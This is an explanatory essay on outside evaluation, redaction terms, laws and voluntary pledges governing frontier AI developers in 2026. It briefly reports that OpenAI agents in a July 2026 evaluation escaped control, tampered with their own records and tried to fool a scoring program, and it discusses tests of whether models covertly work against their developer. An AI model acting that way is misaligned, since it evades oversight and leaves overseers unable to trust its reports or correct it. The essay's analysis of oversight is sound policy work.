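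Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the hidden information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

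METR's terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrower work and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it had already published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. This placement is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told Reuters two days earlier about evaluators it had previously worked with. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

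OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
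| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with restrictions on talking to staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
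| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

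Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own independent evidence. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also approves a list of employees who can speak to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. An employee is unlikely to report a manager's mistake under those conditions.

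Researchers quickly complained that the pilot was much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow and that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, wrote that the company often gets to approve the members of the evaluation teams.

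OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can also get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, depending on the assessment. This is much more access than an ordinary customer gets, and in some respects more than the Hugging Face investigators had, but less than employees have. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes considerably closer to employee-level access.

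Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It will help OpenAI debug its models, which is a different job from judging whether OpenAI has made them safe. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by thezvi. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is reassuring.

### When is a redaction justified?

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some findings confidential, since publishing them could reveal trade secrets, hazardous details or a customer's private data. If outsiders could publish anything they saw, developers would probably show them less.

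Developers have reasons to hide information that makes them look bad, and some of that information may also be a trade secret. If a model learned to deceive people because of a particular reward in training, that reward may be both a trade secret and the most important fact in the report. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

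A workable rule is to let the developer withhold specific facts while the evaluator controls the conclusions. In the reward example, the evaluator could write that a flaw in training had encouraged deception, that the problem was serious, and that OpenAI or Anthropic had withheld the details. Readers would be warned without seeing the evidence. The rule is harder to apply when a conclusion would reveal those facts, so someone still has to settle disputes.

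Several arrangements could help:

- **Agree on the categories first.** A contract can list what the developer may remove, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does. This is much safer than a right to remove anything non-public, because the developer can't invent a new category after reading the report.
- **Publish objections.** The developer could correct factual errors by a fixed date, with its comments and the evaluator's replies on record. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting such responses and including them in the final record where appropriate. A record of requests to soften the tone would have answered many questions about the Hugging Face report.
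- **Write two versions.** The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, could get the full report while the public gets a summary that the evaluator has certified as fair. Hazardous details would stay private without leaving the company's managers as the only people who knew them.
- **Use an arbitrator.** An outside expert could decide whether a redaction fits the agreed categories. The decision would need a deadline, since a dispute that lasts six months can be as useful to a developer as a veto.
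- **Limit conflicts of interest.** Evaluators could wait for a period before taking a job with a company they had assessed, and former employees could wait before assessing their old employer. OpenAI includes cooling-off periods in its pilot.

Evaluators can also check redactions in a developer's own report. For an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) reviewed unredacted material and interviewed key employees. But a developer can withhold evidence without redacting it. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, it noted that the company relied heavily on private evidence that the company had summarised or left out. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, and it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to exclude the evidence.

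These arrangements also help little if the contract leaves out the most important question, because even evaluators with complete control over their reports can't publish findings on something they had no chance to examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. OpenAI's pilot has such a gap. According to thezvi, none of its four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

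## What do laws and company commitments require?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators are private contracts, and either company can decline to sign another, but laws are harder to avoid. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models, and members of Congress had proposed several more.

A law can require a developer to publish information, send it confidentially to a regulator, or let an outsider check it. Most of these laws require only the first two. Anyone can read a published report, and a regulator can ask questions about a confidential one, but in both the developer describes its own work.

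| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Does it require a check by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025 | No, though the EU can order one |
| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to comply with the Act | Yes for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
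| Illinois' SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Yes, for developers above a certain size |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Yes, but with no penalty for skipping it |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. Under Article 53, the company has to keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and training computation. OpenAI stopped publishing those details with GPT-4, and the Act doesn't require it to resume. A company has to give them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but only if the office asks. Businesses that build products on the model get a shorter set of documents, and the public gets a summary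 of the training data.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

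The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. No outside evaluator had this much power over OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. But the office doesn't have to use this power, and a developer can release a model without waiting for a test.

Companies can show they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Before a company that has signed the Code puts a systemic-risk model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report with its risk assessment, its test results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough. The company must publish a summary only if outsiders need one to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than outsiders who have only its system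 card.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test these models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip these tests if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. The second exception is understandable because there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that offers them unattractive terms is more likely to find none and so qualify for the exception.

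After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue people who test in good faith, a protection similar to the legal safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues describe.

It is less clear how much access evaluators should get before release. The Code asks for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues note can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". They match these terms to their own three access levels, from AL1 (the lowest) to AL3. A developer could use that reading to argue that AL1 is enough.

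Signing the Code is optional. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can propose another way to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Launching a model without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, could now lead to a fine if the model was above the threshold.

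Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, which is a policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments for each new model and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

Developers give other information to the state in confidence. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. People can't obtain these reports through public records requests.

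SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on them. It doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients, so the protection might do little for people like the OpenAI employees who said they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is unclear what would count as failing to follow a framework. The rule may also encourage vague promises, because a company is much harder to fine for breaking a promise to "consider" an outside test than a promise to commission one.

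New York's RAISE Act will apply rules similar to California's from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't require outside audits.

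Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, a long wait given how quickly developers now release models. A yearly audit can't replace tests of each new model, but auditors can check whether the company ran those tests and acted on the results.

Two other California measures concern auditors. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Neither proposal would have required developers to hire an auditor, and AB 1405 would have mattered only once someone had commissioned an audit.

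### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of incident reporting. Goyal and colleagues say that it did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
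- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack doesn't seem to fit any of the first three. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody reported a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The fourth kind is more debatable because the attack began during an evaluation. SB 53 excludes deceptive behaviour only in evaluations designed to bring it out, although Goyal and colleagues summarise the law as covering behaviour "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI's evaluation prompted models "to pursue advanced exploitation", according to a company statement in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI designed it to test hacking, but the agents also tampered with their own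 records. A state lawyer could argue that the tampering deceived the developer outside any test of deception.

The lawyer would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. Goyal and colleagues are probably right that SB 53 didn't require a report, but the law is less clear than their summary suggests.

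The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses almost the same definition but drops the conditions about death and injury. Loss of control alone would be enough, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so people could disagree about whether it covers agents that break out of a test and are then shut down.

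Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it in response to the attack, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

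The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. But it mainly applies to models that companies sell in Europe, and OpenAI's prototype wasn't one of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would group developers by size, and each group would have its own duties plus those of the groups of smaller developers.

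| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each release and report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, have an audit every year and publish the audit report with redactions |
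| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time |

An auditor would check each year whether the developer follows its own framework, while a licensed verifier would assess whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. The verifier's job is more important, because a company with a weak framework could pass every audit just by following it.

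The verifier would judge what is good enough by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows the chance that a model will help someone cause an epidemic, and honest verifiers could disagree widely about it.

The bill includes some protection against lenient verifiers. The government could license only organisations that are independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the risk from models it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to record problems, which most evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill don't have. The developer would still choose its verifier.

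*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a month could cost about $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily stop the developer from releasing or using the model. Defying that order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

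H.R. 9925 was still not law in December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December as part of a larger package. But on 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would cover more kinds of incident and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapse and must be reintroduced.

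The largest change in the revised plan is that stricter state laws would stay in force, so Illinois could keep its audits whatever Congress decided. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets.

Two rival proposals would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where their role would be closer to that of bank examiners than METR's is at Anthropic. The draft is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

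### Voluntary pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have independent experts test their models before release and would publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. There was no penalty for breaking these promises and no one to decide whether a company had broken them, so the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card ended with critics alleging a breach and Google denying it.

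Sixteen companies made further commitments around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for unacceptable risks, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". These pledges led to published frameworks, which SB 53 later made compulsory for large developers in California.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but aviation is a demanding standard because it has had decades of accidents to learn from. Any company could have scored 54%, three times the median, by copying the best practice that its peers had already written down for each criterion.

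Much of the missing material would help an outsider check a company. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a defined limit, an auditor can report that a company ran its tests but can't easily say whether the results should have stopped the release.

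Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' promises rather than their actions, so a company with a vague framework may be more careful than its score suggests, though an outsider would have trouble checking.

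### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
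2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's third layer goes further than SB 53 on outside checks. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, agree on the tests and keep a bad result private.

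The companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. An auditor hired in late December would start before the company had settled the standards the auditor was supposed to check.

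The US government has also influenced releases without passing a law. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The same month, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the Commerce Department lifted the controls a few weeks later. Lau, Frame and Lennett report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. A government can therefore stop a release without giving the public any test results, and developers may prefer an audit law with published rules to such decisions.

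### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that voluntary ones let the company being audited decide too much. OpenAI could keep its own security failures out of the Hugging Face investigation because nobody had the power to add them. A law could set a minimum scope and give the auditor a right to the records. It would also reduce the disadvantage careful developers face, since their competitors would have to spend time on audits too. Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing in June 2026.

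The best objection is that auditors may not yet know how to do the job. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, supports outside assessment but warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are one example of this difficulty. If a law required a yes-or-no certificate every year, auditors would have to issue one anyway, and the public might trust it more than the auditors did.

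Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, answers that a law doesn't need to fix the technical standards. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and let them update their methods as the science improves. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, adds that competition between verifiers would encourage better methods. But competition could just as easily reward the verifier that causes developers the least trouble. The threat of losing a licence would help, but catastrophes are rare, so a verifier might stay in business for years before anyone could prove it was too lenient.

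Cost is a weaker objection for the developers these proposals cover. To count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must have spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Three annual basic audits would cost $1.8 million at the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, which is less than 0.2% of that spending. Finding qualified staff is harder than paying for the audits, since the same few organisations already test models for several companies.

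The industry's larger complaint is that companies must follow different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state rules with federal ones would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is more an argument for one national audit rule than against audits.

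Companies also fear that auditors will expose trade secrets or users' private data. The Illinois audits may show whether the law can manage this risk, though redactions could make the published results much less useful. Even an auditor with a legal right to every document could miss an important one if employees don't feel safe pointing it out. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the original federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.
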